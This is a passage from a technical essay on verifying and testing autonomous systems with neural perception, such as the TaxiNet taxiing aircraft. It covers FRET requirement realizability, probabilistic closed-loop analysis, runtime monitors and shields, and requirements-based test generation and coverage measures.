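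The proposed repair changes the first requirement so that ambiguity or risk also obliges the robot to use several modalities before confirming. The researchers ran the check again but don't report the result. Judging by the formulas, the three requirements no longer contradict one another, but the repair creates two other problems. First, FRET translates "before confirm_command" so that the robot may not confirm at the tick of the trigger. With "whenever", every tick with ambiguity is a trigger, so the robot can't confirm a command until the ambiguity has gone, even if it has used several modalities. Second, the three requirements no longer oblige the robot to confirm at all. Replacing "whenever" with "upon" would fix the first problem, but fixing the second would take another requirement.

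### What remains after FRET removes a probability

Ten of the 117 requirements contain a probability. FRET can't yet check the realizability of these requirements, so it removes the probability and checks the remaining LTL formula. The effect of removing the probability depends on whether it is a lower or an upper limit.

Removing a lower bound on probability makes a requirement stricter. For example, "Whenever obstacle the detector shall with probability >= 0.9 within 10 ticks satisfy reported" becomes G(*o* → F≤10 *d*), which allows no late reports. If the stricter version is realizable, so is the original, because an implementation that always responds in time also does so with probability at least 0.9.

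But an "unrealizable" result can be a false alarm if the check leaves out probabilities. Suppose one requirement says that the aircraft brakes at the next tick with a probability of at least 0.5, and another says the same about releasing the brake. A component can satisfy both by tossing a coin, but without the probabilities they contradict each other. The conflicts in the dressing study would remain even if the probabilities were included. The requirement to confirm immediately has no probability, so the robot must confirm every time, and the chance that it uses several modalities first is 0 instead of the required value above 0.9.

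Removing the probability from the requirement to detect potential collisions does not change what it requires. Because its timing is "immediately", the probability bound of 0.9 has no effect. The formula already requires detection with certainty, although the researchers chose 0.9 to require less.

An upper limit causes a more serious problem. As an example for TaxiNet, Mavridou and colleagues write "The aircraft shall with probability < 0.001 eventually satisfy turn > prescribedDegree". This limits the risk of turning too far. The documentation for PRISM reads formulas of this form the same way, as an upper limit on the chance of an unwanted event. In the algorithm that Mavridou and colleagues published for the extended language, the probability is an operator around the temporal formula, P<0.001[F(turn > prescribedDegree)]. If FRET simply removes that operator, what remains is

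F(turn > prescribedDegree),

which *requires* the aircraft to turn too far at some point. The meaning has reversed. This is an inference from the published descriptions, and none of them reports what the tool does with such a requirement. If the inference is correct, the check could report a conflict with a requirement that the aircraft never turn too far, even though the two agree. It could also miss a real conflict.

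Engineers can avoid the problem by putting the probability bound on the opposite event. "With probability > 0.999 never satisfy turn > prescribedDegree" means the same as the original requirement. Dropping the probability leaves G ¬(turn > prescribedDegree), which is stricter than intended but correctly forbids turns above prescribedDegree.

### Analysing the network, controller and aircraft together

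A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can evaluate these formulas with their probabilities, but it needs a model of the whole loop from camera to aircraft. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built one for TaxiNet without modelling the camera or looking inside the network. They proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the aircraft's sideways position into five ranges and its heading into three.
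2. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it mistook each range for another.
3. They used these frequencies as the probabilities of each reading, given the true position and heading.
4. They combined them with simple models of the controller and the aircraft into a Markov chain, and PRISM computed the probability of an error.

The frequencies for the heading were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
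|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

An error means that the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline or has turned more than 35 degrees from it. The first two steps show how misreadings combine. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. With a probability of 0.27, the controller steers right, usually because the network has misread the heading as left, and the aircraft ends up right of the centreline and pointing right. With a probability of 0.037, the controller then steers right again and the aircraft exceeds 35 degrees. The probability of an error after these two steps is therefore about 0.01, ten times a limit of 0.001, although the controller responds sensibly to every reading. The model is coarse, since one steering command moves the aircraft from one range to the next, so this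 figure is not a reliable estimate for a real aircraft.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime guard, which uses rules to detect neuron values that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the guard, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts. The guard rejected 18% of the images and raised the accuracy of the heading from 70% to 76%. The effect in the loop is larger because the error above requires two misreadings. Repeating the two-step calculation with the guard gives 0.4% instead of 1%.

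The guard still passed 2,190 of the 3,333 images in which the network misread the heading. The model also treats repeated attempts as independent, so it gives three failures in a row a probability of 0.6%. But if low sun caused the first failure, it will probably cause the next two.

The analysis assumes that the images in operation are independent and come from the same distribution as the test images. Measuring the frequencies on a finite set of images adds further uncertainty. The researchers computed confidence intervals to account for this, but the computation did not finish within two hours for more than four time steps.

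Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much the first assumption matters. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then built a separate model for each condition and combined two stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and the table gives the worst case:

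| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3% |
| Bright | Dark | 32% |
| Dark | Bright | 37% |
| Dark | Dark | 55% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 31% |

The pooled figure is wrong for both day and night. An airline that flew only in daylight would reject a system that might be acceptable in those conditions, and one that flew only at night would greatly underestimate the danger. The same effect appeared in a model of a small racing car with a laser scanner, where the worst-case probability of an error was 7% for four right turns and 34% for four left turns.

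The order of conditions is often unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for any sequence. Suppose a condition on the aircraft's likely positions holds at the start of the first stretch, every stretch preserves it, and no stretch has an error probability above *ε*. Then *k* stretches in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. With *ε* = 3% and ten stretches, the limit is 26%. The true probability may be much lower, because the rule uses the worst case for every stretch.

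Separating light from dark accounts for one cause of error that persists from image to image. Within each condition, the model still draws every reading independently, so it doesn't account for a skid mark that causes errors for two seconds. The analysis can include such a cause only if somebody thinks of it and collects images of it.

Retraining the network also makes the results outdated. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate part of the repeated work. Their templates turn structured requirements into formulas for PRISM and other tools, and the results go directly into the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is safe. Someone would still have to run the retrained network on labelled images and update the model.

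### Proving a contract for the network

Another approach is to prove that the network itself meets a requirement, such as the earlier limit of 1 metre on its position error, G(|*y* − *ŷ*| ≤ 1). A neural-network verifier takes a mathematically defined set of inputs and tries to prove that the output stays within given limits for all of them. Proving this requirement would therefore take a mathematical description of every image the camera could take from a given position. Researchers instead use a mathematical model of the sensor or a second network that generates images, and the proof depends on how accurate that substitute is. According to Watson and colleagues, such verification generally works only for networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model.

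If the contract is true, it gives the strongest result available, because the controller can rely on it at every tick. But if it is false, even occasionally, the proof about the whole system no longer applies, and there is no estimate of the risk to replace it. For example, TaxiNet's average position error in the 2023 study was 1.185 metres, so the error must exceed 1 metre on some images. Checking the contract shows only that this network is not good enough, whereas the probabilistic model estimates how often the aircraft would reach an unsafe state. For today's vision networks, that estimate is usually more useful.

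### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

FRET can export its formulas to tools that check them during operation. NASA lists a connection to Copilot, which monitors C programs, and *Plenty to FRET About* mentions one to R2U2, another monitoring tool. To check R2″, a monitor needs only the current signals and the last two values of *d*.

A monitor can evaluate only the signals it receives and, like the controller, it does not receive *o*. It can check G(*d* → *b*), but not R1′ or G(*o* → *d*), because both contain *o*.

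Engineers have a few ways around this. They can add an independent sensor and monitor whether it agrees with the network. They can also look for signs that the network missed something earlier. Suppose *near* means that a reported obstacle is less than 20 metres away. An obstacle that first appears in the reports at that distance was probably visible before, so the monitor can check

G((*d* ∧ ¬Y *d*) → ¬*near*).

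In FRETish, this is "upon *d* the detector shall immediately satisfy !*near*". A person who steps out from behind a van would also violate this requirement, and it would not catch an obstacle that the network never reports. Still, frequent violations would show that the assumption about the detector is wrong, possibly before an accident happens.

The third option is to monitor the network's internal behaviour, as the TaxiNet guard does. This approach can reject correct outputs. Of the 1,983 images that the guard rejected, the network had read the heading correctly in 840.

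An alarm is useful only if the system can still reach a safe state. A taxiing aircraft can stop when its monitor raises an alarm, but one about to touch down has fewer options. The requirements therefore need to specify what happens after an alarm, and engineers can check them for realizability like any other requirements.

### Correcting unsafe outputs

A *shield* goes further than a monitor by replacing an unsafe output before it takes effect. The realizability check already computes the viable states, which are most of what a shield needs. If an output is permitted and leads to a viable state, the shield lets it pass. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an output that meets both conditions.

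For the taxiing aircraft, the shield would apply the brake if there was a report in the last three ticks. If there was no such report, it would release the brake on a clearance. Otherwise, it would leave the decision to the controller. This would make even a learned controller satisfy the braking rule over *d* and R2″, without anyone having to analyse its network. But the shield also reads *d*, so it can't correct perception errors such as a missed obstacle.

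*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate safety agent stops it when a laser scanner, rather than a neural network, detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The researchers wrote the safety requirement in FRET and used a model checker to examine every possible execution of the agent's program. They verified the connection between the agent and the robot's software with a second tool, Dafny, and tested the complete system in simulation and in the laboratory.

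The agent doesn't have to predict how the navigation software behaves, so its proof remains valid if someone replaces that software with a neural network. Unlike the navigation software, the agent is also small enough to verify exhaustively. However, it enforces only one simple rule, and stopping has to be safe in every situation where it might intervene.

The proof covers what the agent does once it has been informed that an obstacle is too close. Benjumea and colleagues state that their framework doesn't verify the low-level processing of sensor data, the communication between programs or the safety of the robot as a whole. The agent and the navigation software also use the same laser scan, so if the scanner misses a glass door, the navigation software may drive the robot towards it and the agent will get no warning. An independent sensor would make this shared failure less likely.

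The threshold also depends on physics that the temporal formula leaves out. "Immediately" means within the same tick, but a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A sensor or software delay of that length would use up the whole margin before the brakes had any effect.

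## Generating tests from temporal-logic requirements

A controller can be faulty even when its requirements are realizable, so engineers also have to run it and check whether it complies. Testing can account for over half of a project's development costs, according to the survey *Requirements-Based Test Generation* (2025). Tests derived from the code can find coding errors but may miss cases where the programmer misunderstood the task. Tests derived from the requirements can find both, and a program can generate these tests from the formulas that engineers have already written for simulation and the realizability check.

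### Turning a counterexample into a test

A model checker searches a model for a run that violates a formula. A test generator gives it a claim that the engineer hopes is false. Suppose the engineer wants a test in which the tower clears the aircraft (*c*) while an obstacle is ahead (*o*):

1. Write the desired situation as a formula, F(*c* ∧ *o*).
2. Claim that it never happens, G ¬(*c* ∧ *o*). Researchers call this claim a *trap property*.
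3. Give the claim and a model to the model checker.
4. If the claim is false, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a trace in which the situation does happen. Its inputs become the inputs of the test.
5. Run the real controller on these inputs and decide whether its outputs are correct.

The model in step 3 can be a design of the controller. If no design exists yet, the requirements can serve as the model, and the model checker may then return any trace that satisfies all of them.

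The procedure that makes the decision in step 5 is called the *test oracle*. The simplest oracle compares the controller's outputs with those in the counterexample, but it will reject a correct controller wherever the requirements allow more than one output. A safer oracle records what the controller does and evaluates all the requirements on that trace.

If the model checker instead proves the claim, no run of the model contains the desired situation, so no test for it exists. The engineer then needs to find out why.

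### Coverage of a requirement

The generator needs a list of situations to test, and the engineer needs to know when there are enough tests. Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006), in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, defined coverage measures directly on the formulas. Each measure produces a list of *test obligations*, conditions that some test must meet.

The weakest measure is *requirements coverage*, which needs, for each requirement, one test that satisfies it. Vacuous satisfaction counts, so a test in which *A* never becomes true is enough to cover a requirement of the form G(*A* → *B*).

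*Antecedent coverage* excludes such tests by adding that *A* must be true at some tick:

G(*A* → *B*) ∧ F *A*

*Unique-first-cause coverage* (UFC) is stricter. It adapts MC/DC, a code coverage criterion used in aviation, and requires tests in which each basic condition in the formula determines the outcome by itself. For *A* ∨ *B*, one test must have *A* true and *B* false, and another the reverse. For a formula that begins with G, the requirement must hold throughout the test, and the condition must be what makes it true at some tick.

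MC/DC also requires tests in which a branching decision is false. Whalen and colleagues generate only tests in which the requirement is true, because no run of a correct system violates it.

### The FLIP definition

Unique first cause (UFC) has a weakness because it considers only what first makes a formula true. Suppose the aircraft must eventually warn people on the taxiway by horn (*h*) or by light (*l*), F(*h* ∨ *l*). In one trace, it sounds the horn at tick 1 and flashes the light at tick 2. Under UFC, this trace counts as a test of the horn because the horn makes the formula true first. But the light would make the formula true even without the horn, so the trace doesn't show that the horn matters.

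Pecheur, Raimondi and Brat (2009), in *A Formal Analysis of Requirements-Based Testing*, therefore start from a definition of what an adequate test is. A trace is an adequate test for an atom *a* in a formula *φ* if

- *φ* is true on the trace, and
- changing only the values of *a*, at any number of ticks, can make *φ* false.

They write FLIP(*φ*, *a*) for the set of all such traces. They also give rules for computing a formula [*φ*]ₐ that is true on exactly these traces. Some of the rules, for an atom *a* that occurs in *φ* but not in *ψ*, are:

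| Requirement | Obligation for *a* |
|---|---|
| *a* | *a* |
| *φ* ∧ *ψ* | [*φ*]ₐ ∧ *ψ* |
| *φ* ∨ *ψ* | [*φ*]ₐ ∧ ¬*ψ* |
| X *φ* | X [*φ*]ₐ |
| G *φ* | G *φ* ∧ F [*φ*]ₐ |
| F *φ* | F *φ* ∧ G(*φ* → [*φ*]ₐ) |

For the horn, the last rule gives F *h* ∧ G ¬*l*, which means the aircraft must sound the horn at some tick and never flash the light. UFC and FLIP agree on a formula that applies G to a plain combination of signals, but they can differ when an "eventually" or "until" contains alternatives.

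Pecheur and colleagues proved that the rules accept all adequate tests and no others, provided that each atom occurs only once. If an atom occurs several times, they treat each occurrence as a separate atom. That can produce obligations that no real trace meets, because one signal can't be both true and false at the same tick. Conditions such as *x* ≤ 0 and *x* > 0 cause the same problem, because changing one always changes the other.

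The obligations don't depend on a model of the system, but finding tests that meet them does. Pecheur and colleagues applied them to a textbook model in which two processes share a resource, and required that whenever both are trying to access it, at least one eventually does. A test showing that the first process alone can satisfy this requirement needs a run in which the second never gets access. The model checker NuSMV found such a run, but a real test has to end, so it can only show that the second process didn't get access while it was being observed. The paper leaves the question of how to test infinite runs with finite tests to future work.

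Whalen and colleagues proposed a treatment of UFC in which a test must meet every obligation in full up to the tick at which a condition shows its effect. After that tick, the test only has to be the beginning of some run that could satisfy the requirement. For example, a test of "keep braking until the tower calls" can end before the call, as long as the aircraft kept braking until the test ended.

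### Obligations for the release rule

The repaired rule R2′ requires the aircraft to release its brake on a clearance, unless there was an obstacle at the current tick or either of the two before it. With *p* for such a recent obstacle, the rule is G((*c* ∧ ¬*p*) → ¬*b*), which is the same as

G(¬*c* ∨ *p* ∨ ¬*b*).

Both UFC and FLIP need a tick for each of the three parts at which that part is true and the other two are false:

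| Part that makes the rule true | *c* | *p* | *b* | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬*c* | 0 | 0 | 1 | The aircraft brakes with no recent obstacle and no clearance |
| *p* | 1 | 1 | 1 | The clearance comes too early and the aircraft keeps braking |
| ¬*b* | 1 | 0 | 0 | The way is clear and the aircraft releases its brake on a clearance |

R1′ requires braking whenever *p* is true, so every correct controller produces (1,1,1) when the tower clears it too early. Such a controller also produces (1,0,0) when R2′ applies. The requirements allow the braking in (0,0,1) but don't require it. The controller described earlier, which brakes only when *p* is true, never produces (0,0,1).

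If the model is that controller's design, the model checker will prove that (0,0,1) can't happen. If the model is the requirements, the checker will return a trace with *b* = 1, but the real controller will respond to the same inputs with *b* = 0. An oracle that compares outputs would then report a failure, while one that evaluates the requirements would pass the controller but leave the obligation unmet, so a correct controller may never reach full coverage.

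The unmet obligation is still useful because it shows the engineer that the requirements don't specify whether an aircraft with no clearance and no obstacle should stay where it is. If it should, someone has to write another requirement.

This freedom also makes a fixed list of inputs unreliable. Suppose the engineer wants an obstacle to appear one tick after the aircraft brakes without being required to. The engineer can't know in advance when that will happen, so the test has to react to the controller. *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) generates such tests by treating testing as a game in which the tester and the system cooperate to reach the goal. In *Online Test Synthesis From Requirements* (Sankur, Jéron and colleagues), the tester chooses inputs during the run with Monte Carlo tree search, a reinforcement-learning technique for finding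 promising moves, and monitors the requirements for violations. If the controller never brakes without being required to, even an adaptive test can't reach the situation.

### What each measure would catch

The three obligations treat *p* as a single signal, but *p* is shorthand for *o* ∨ Y *o* ∨ Y Y *o*. Expanding *p* gives the rule five parts instead of three, and UFC then requires separate tests for an obstacle at the current tick, one tick earlier and two ticks earlier.

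This greatly affects which faults the tests find. The table covers four faulty controllers. The results assume that the generator returns the shortest possible test for each obligation of R1′ and R2′, with unused inputs set to 0, and that the oracle evaluates both requirements.

| Fault | Requirements coverage | Antecedent coverage | UFC, *p* as one signal | UFC, *p* written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
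| Never releases the brake | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Releases on every clearance, even with an obstacle ahead | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Brakes only while the obstacle is present | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Keeps braking for one extra tick instead of two | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Requirements coverage detects no faults because a one-tick test with no obstacle and no clearance meets all its obligations. Only the test suite in the last column includes a test with an obstacle at tick 0 and a clearance at tick 2, which exposes the controller that stops braking one tick too soon.

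That test comes from R2′, although the controller violates R1′, the requirement to keep braking. The UFC obligation for *b* in R1′ is (*o* ∨ Y *o* ∨ Y Y *o*) ∧ *b*, and a test with an obstacle at the current tick is enough to meet it. An engineer could therefore reach full UFC coverage of R1′ alone without checking that the brake stays on after the obstacle has gone.

Random inputs work well on this example because a short pattern, an obstacle followed by two clear ticks, is enough to expose the last fault. If an obstacle is present or absent with equal probability at each tick, a run of ten ticks has a 77% chance of containing that pattern. If R1′ required ten extra ticks of braking and the controller braked for only nine, the run would need an obstacle followed by ten clear ticks. The chance of that pattern ending at any given tick is 1 in 2,048.

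### Tests for a flight guidance system

Whalen and colleagues tried their measures on the part of a flight guidance system that selects its modes of operation. The system compares an aircraft's actual position, speed and altitude with the desired ones and computes commands to reduce the difference. The researchers had a model close to a production design, and 293 requirements in LTL that the model was already known to satisfy. They generated a set of tests for each measure and then ran the tests on the model to see how much of it they exercised:

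| | Requirements coverage | Antecedent coverage | UFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap properties | 293 | 293 | 887 |
| Tests found | 293 | 293 | 715 |
| Generation time | 3 min | 14 min | 35 min |
| Variable values reached | 37% | 99% | 99% |
| Transitions exercised | 32% | 90% | 99% |
| Decisions seen both true and false | 46% | 86% | 83% |
| MC/DC of the model | 0.3% | 24% | 54% |

Test generation was fast enough to be practical, even in 2006. However, requirements coverage is nearly useless here because most of the requirements have the form G(*a* → X *b*), and the model checker satisfied them with runs in which *a* was false.

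Tests generated for antecedent coverage exercised slightly more decisions than those generated for UFC, even though antecedent coverage is the weaker measure. The researchers traced this to variables that the requirements don't mention. The model checker can give these variables any value, and the values in the antecedent tests happened to exercise more decisions. Any coverage figure therefore depends partly on how these variables happen to be set.

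For 172 of the 887 trap properties, the model checker proved that no test exists. In each case, part of a requirement had no effect, because the model satisfied the requirement without it. Many of these cases were harmless, since the designers had built something stricter than the requirement. Others exposed previously unknown weaknesses in requirements that had already passed formal verification. A list of conditions that have no effect may be as useful to an engineer as the tests.

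Even the UFC tests reached only 54% of the model's MC/DC obligations. One reason is that many requirements refer to a complicated condition by a single name. For example, the system is in "independent mode" if either of two combinations of approach settings is active. The requirement mentions only the mode, so one test with the mode on was enough, whichever combination activated it. Treating *p* as one signal has the same effect. Whalen and colleagues recommend stating requirements in terms of inputs, or adding requirements that define each internal name.

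### Do these tests find faults?

Exercising a model is only a proxy for finding faults. In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, a follow-up with the same main title, Staats, Whalen and colleagues measured fault finding directly on four avionics systems. They made 600 faulty copies of each system, each with one operator, variable or constant changed. For each coverage measure and system, they generated tests and randomly removed redundant ones to produce 25 small test sets. They compared each set with random tests of about the same total length.

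The table gives the average share of faulty copies that the tests caught on each system, with the matching random tests in the row below each measure:

| Tests | DWM 1 | DWM 2 | Latctl | Vertmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements coverage | 77.8% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 22.4% |
| Random, same length | 78.7% | 1.6% | 49.8% | 26.6% |
| Antecedent coverage | 78.6% | 0.0% | 59.0% | 46.9% |
| Random, same length | 78.7% | 1.3% | 62.1% | 42.5% |
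| UFC | 88.0% | 5.4% | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| Random, same length | 81.6% | 9.4% | 82.7% | 72.2% |

Random tests did better than tests built for requirements coverage on all four systems. The paper reports that they also did better than tests built for antecedent coverage on every system, but its averages show the antecedent-coverage tests ahead on Vertmax. Tests built for UFC did better than random tests on three of the four systems.

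Staats and colleagues attribute the poor results to how model checkers work. A model checker searches for any counterexample and tends to return short ones in which most inputs keep their default value of false. Such a test can meet its obligation while the system does almost nothing, whereas a random test exercises at least some behavior. The problem is smaller for UFC because its obligations are complicated enough to force more realistic sequences.

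UFC failed on DWM 2 because of how the requirements were written. Many of them compare a variable with the sum of two numbers, each selected by its own list of conditions. UFC generates few obligations for a formula of that form. Merging the two lists into one gives more obligations, because each combination of conditions then appears explicitly.

UFC also outperforms the weaker measures partly because its test suites are larger. On Vertmax, UFC needed more than ten times as many tests as either of the others. Random tests caught 42.5% of the faults when they were as long as the antecedent tests and 72.2% when they were as long as the UFC tests. So about 30 points came from having more tests. Choosing the tests by UFC added another nine points on Vertmax, but only 2.5 on Latctl.

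The study probably overstates how many faults requirement-based tests catch in practice, because it counted a faulty copy as caught if any of its outputs differed from those of the correct system. Engineers who test a new controller have no correct version to compare it with. If they use the requirements as the oracle instead, they won't notice a wrong value on an output that no requirement constrains. This affects random tests as well, so the study's comparison of the two may still hold, but the percentages would be lower.

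Four systems are also a small sample, and the artificial faults are all small changes to a working program. None represents a missing function, although omissions are a leading cause of software failures in operation. Staats and colleagues summarise an earlier study by the same group, which found that tests built for MC/DC on the model generally caught more faults than UFC tests, though often not by much.

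On this evidence, UFC is worth using as a minimum, with random tests added because they take almost no effort to generate. A coverage percentage alone is a poor measure of how good the tests are. NASA includes a coverage measure with FRET's test generator. Before interpreting its figure, an engineer should check which obligations it counts and whether the requirements use single names for complicated conditions.

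Companies outside NASA have also begun to generate tests from FRETish. Engineers from the medical technology company Carl Zeiss Meditec and the software company tiac systems describe their approach in the talk *Level Up Your Embedded Testing Game* (Schlotter and Kastner, 2024). They turn the requirements into scripts for Robot Framework, a general testing tool, and a second tool runs the scripts automatically on the actual hardware. They expect this to save time and reduce maintenance.

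### How tests inherit the gaps in the requirements

A test suite can fully cover R1′ and R2′ without testing an icy taxiway, because neither formula mentions ice. Measuring code coverage doesn't solve this. Whalen and colleagues point out that if the programmers left out a function, it has no code to count as uncovered, so a weak set of tests can still score well. Low code coverage is more informative, but it could mean that a requirement is missing, that the code does something nobody asked for, or that the tests are poor. Measuring requirements coverage as well helps to separate these explanations. If the tests cover the requirements thoroughly but part of the code never runs, the requirements and the code don't match. Neither measure can detect a function that is missing from both.

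A wrong requirement leads to wrong tests. If an engineer writes R1 with "upon" instead of "whenever", a controller that brakes for one tick and then rolls on will pass every test derived from R1, however strong the coverage measure. Simulation is better for catching this mistake because a person judges the trace.

These coverage measures also handle numeric limits poorly, because they treat a condition such as "visibility *v* is at least 800 metres" as a single atom that is either true or false. A generator may choose 5,000 metres for true and 0 for false, and code that mistakenly uses 80 instead of 800 would pass both tests. Testers usually guard against this with *boundary value analysis*, which adds tests just below, at and just above each limit. An engineer can get a model checker to generate such tests by adding obligations such as *v* = 799 and *v* = 800.

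### What assumptions do to a set of tests

Assumptions about the environment limit the traces that the model checker may return. Without them, it can return input sequences that could never occur, such as one in which an aircraft moves from one taxiway to another in a single tick. Such tests waste time, and a correct controller may fail them.

But every assumption also removes tests. If the engineer assumes that the tower never clears an aircraft with an obstacle ahead, G ¬(*o* ∧ *c*), the obligation for an obstacle at the current tick can no longer be met. If the engineer also assumes that no clearance comes in the two ticks after an obstacle, *c* and *p* are never true together and the row (1,1,1) disappears. One of the four faulty controllers, which releases its brake on every clearance, would then pass every test. If the tool leaves impossible obligations out of its count, it can still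 report 100% coverage.

The aircraft would then be untested in the situation that R2′ was rewritten to handle. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they leave no traces, so the model checker vacuously proves every trap property.

Engineers can avoid this by generating two sets of tests. In one, all the assumptions hold and the controller must meet all its requirements. In the other, each test deliberately breaks one assumption and needs its own requirements, because the usual ones no longer apply. For an early clearance, R1′ without any assumption is suitable, since the aircraft should brake for an obstacle whatever the tower says.

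For the taxiing aircraft, the most important assumption to drop is the one about the neural network. If the engineer assumes that the network reports every obstacle, G(*o* → *d*), no generated test includes a missed obstacle. Dropping the assumption produces traces in which an obstacle is present but the report is missing for one tick, or for five. An engineer can feed these reports directly to the controller and observe how it responds. These tests don't exercise the network, because it needs camera images as input and the tests contain only the values of *o*, *c* and *d*.

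## Running requirement-based tests on a system with a neural network in it

A generated test for the taxiing aircraft is a table of true-or-false values, such as *o* = 1 (an obstacle is ahead) at ticks 2 and 3. A programmed controller can read these values directly, but the neural network takes camera images as input, and many different images fit *o* = 1. The obstacle may be a fuel truck in sunshine or a mechanic at dusk, and the network may detect one and miss the other. Someone therefore has to decide which images to use for each test and produce them.

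If a model's inputs are a few named quantities, a solver can choose their values for a test. *MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) trains a decision tree or a small network to imitate the model under test. It translates the imitation and the required property into a formula, and the SMT solver Z3 looks for an input that breaks the property, such as one that the imitation labels as a dog but not as an animal. If the real model handles that input correctly, the input is added to the imitation's training data and the search is repeated. This method doesn't work for "an obstacle is ahead", because nobody can write that condition as a formula over pixels.

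### Describing scenes with parameters

An engineer can use the language Scenic to describe scenes, which a vehicle simulator then renders as images. A Scenic program might place a van 10 to 60 metres ahead, within 3 metres of the centreline and at any angle, with the sun between 5 and 60 degrees above the horizon. Each run of the program generates one scene that fits the description. VerifAI, a companion toolkit, chooses values from these ranges, runs the simulator and evaluates a temporal-logic requirement on the resulting trace.

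Fremont and colleagues used the two tools in 2020 to test TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway, and traced these failures to their causes. They then retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failures.

Bennaceur and colleagues also used Scenic to test the braking car, together with a grammar in which a scenario consists of an actor, an environment and a behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm combines the options for each. Because every scenario follows the grammar, an engineer can trace a failure to the attributes that produced it and extend the search by adding an actor such as a pet.

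A simulator has the true value of *o*, so it can evaluate R1′ and the detector's requirement G(*o* → *d*), which a runtime monitor on the aircraft can't do. A generated test sets the input *o* in advance for every tick, but in a simulation *o* depends on the aircraft's motion. Whether the van is ahead at tick 30, for example, depends on how far the aircraft has rolled by then, and an aircraft that brakes early may never reach the situation the test was meant to create. The engineer should therefore check the recorded trace to confirm that the run met its test obligation.

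Scenes also have more combinations than anyone can run. Four parameters with three values each already allow 81. A *covering array* is a much smaller set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Here, nine tests are enough:

| Test | Obstacle | Light | Weather | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Van | Day | Dry | Asphalt |
| 2 | Van | Dusk | Rain | Concrete |
| 3 | Van | Night | Fog | Snow |
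| 4 | Person | Day | Rain | Snow |
| 5 | Person | Dusk | Fog | Asphalt |
| 6 | Person | Night | Dry | Concrete |
| 7 | Animal | Day | Fog | Concrete |
| 8 | Animal | Dusk | Dry | Snow |
| 9 | Animal | Night | Rain | Asphalt |

If the network misses people at night whatever the weather, test 6 exposes the fault. But the nine tests include only nine of the 27 combinations of obstacle, light and weather, and none would expose a network that misses people only at night in the rain. Larger arrays can cover every combination of three values, but they require more tests.

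### Generating images from the words of a requirement

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, do without a scene description and have an image generator produce the tests from the requirement's own wording. One of their requirements is that a driving network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. It comes from a Virginia law against following too closely. The researchers made the condition narrower than the law and the demand weaker, so that every violation of the requirement also breaks the law. Their method has four steps:

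1. Label the training images with terms from a glossary, such as "in the same lane". For the driving images, a program derives the labels from a graph of the vehicles and lanes in the scene. For animals, a model that answers questions about pictures supplies them.
2. Select the images that satisfy the requirement's condition and use them to fine-tune a general image generator called Flux. This took about 80 minutes per requirement for the driving images.
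3. Prompt the generator with the condition to get new images.
4. Run the network under test on these images and check whether its output meets the second half of the requirement.

Fine-tuning matters because, without it, the generator produced realistic but unsuitable images, with cars facing the wrong way and the camera at varying heights.

The researchers wrote 23 requirements for four datasets. They generated 1,000 images per requirement and repeated this ten times.

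| Dataset | Requirements | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | A very thick 7 must get the label 7 | About 97% of tests passed or better, except for the thick 7s |
| Faces | 6 | Glasses and a hat: the label must be "eyeglasses" | Below 90% on two requirements with human labels, on four with automatic ones |
| Simulated driving | 7 | Red or yellow light: decelerate | No failures on two, 99.7% passed on two, far fewer on three |
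| Animals | 4 | Feathers, wings, a beak and two legs: some kind of bird | 93.7% to 99.5% passed, across three networks |

In the first three datasets, the tests produced failures on 17 of 19 requirements. But a failure counts only if the image satisfies the requirement's condition, which the generator doesn't guarantee. Automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of these images satisfied the condition, as did 82.3% of the driving images. The researchers also looked at 30 failing images for each of the ten cases with pass rates below 90%.

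Two of these cases show why a person has to inspect the failing images. On the rule about red lights, the failing images did show a red light, but a distant one. The researchers suggest adding a distance to the requirement, so the test exposed a vague requirement as much as a faulty network. Another rule requires the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failing images had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The researchers then took images showing a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead out of the generator's training data. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image also had a vehicle within 10 metres.

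Mozumder and colleagues report false-positive rates below 11.5%, but they define the rate as the share of *all* tests that fail on an invalid image. An engineer who has to work through the failures needs to know what share of them are genuine. For the green light, the false-positive rate was 11.3%, yet every failure the researchers inspected was invalid, so the share of genuine failures was about zero. The failures of requirements with a 99.7% pass rate may also be invalid. The researchers didn't inspect them, and three failures in 1,000 are few compared with the number of images that may not fit the condition.

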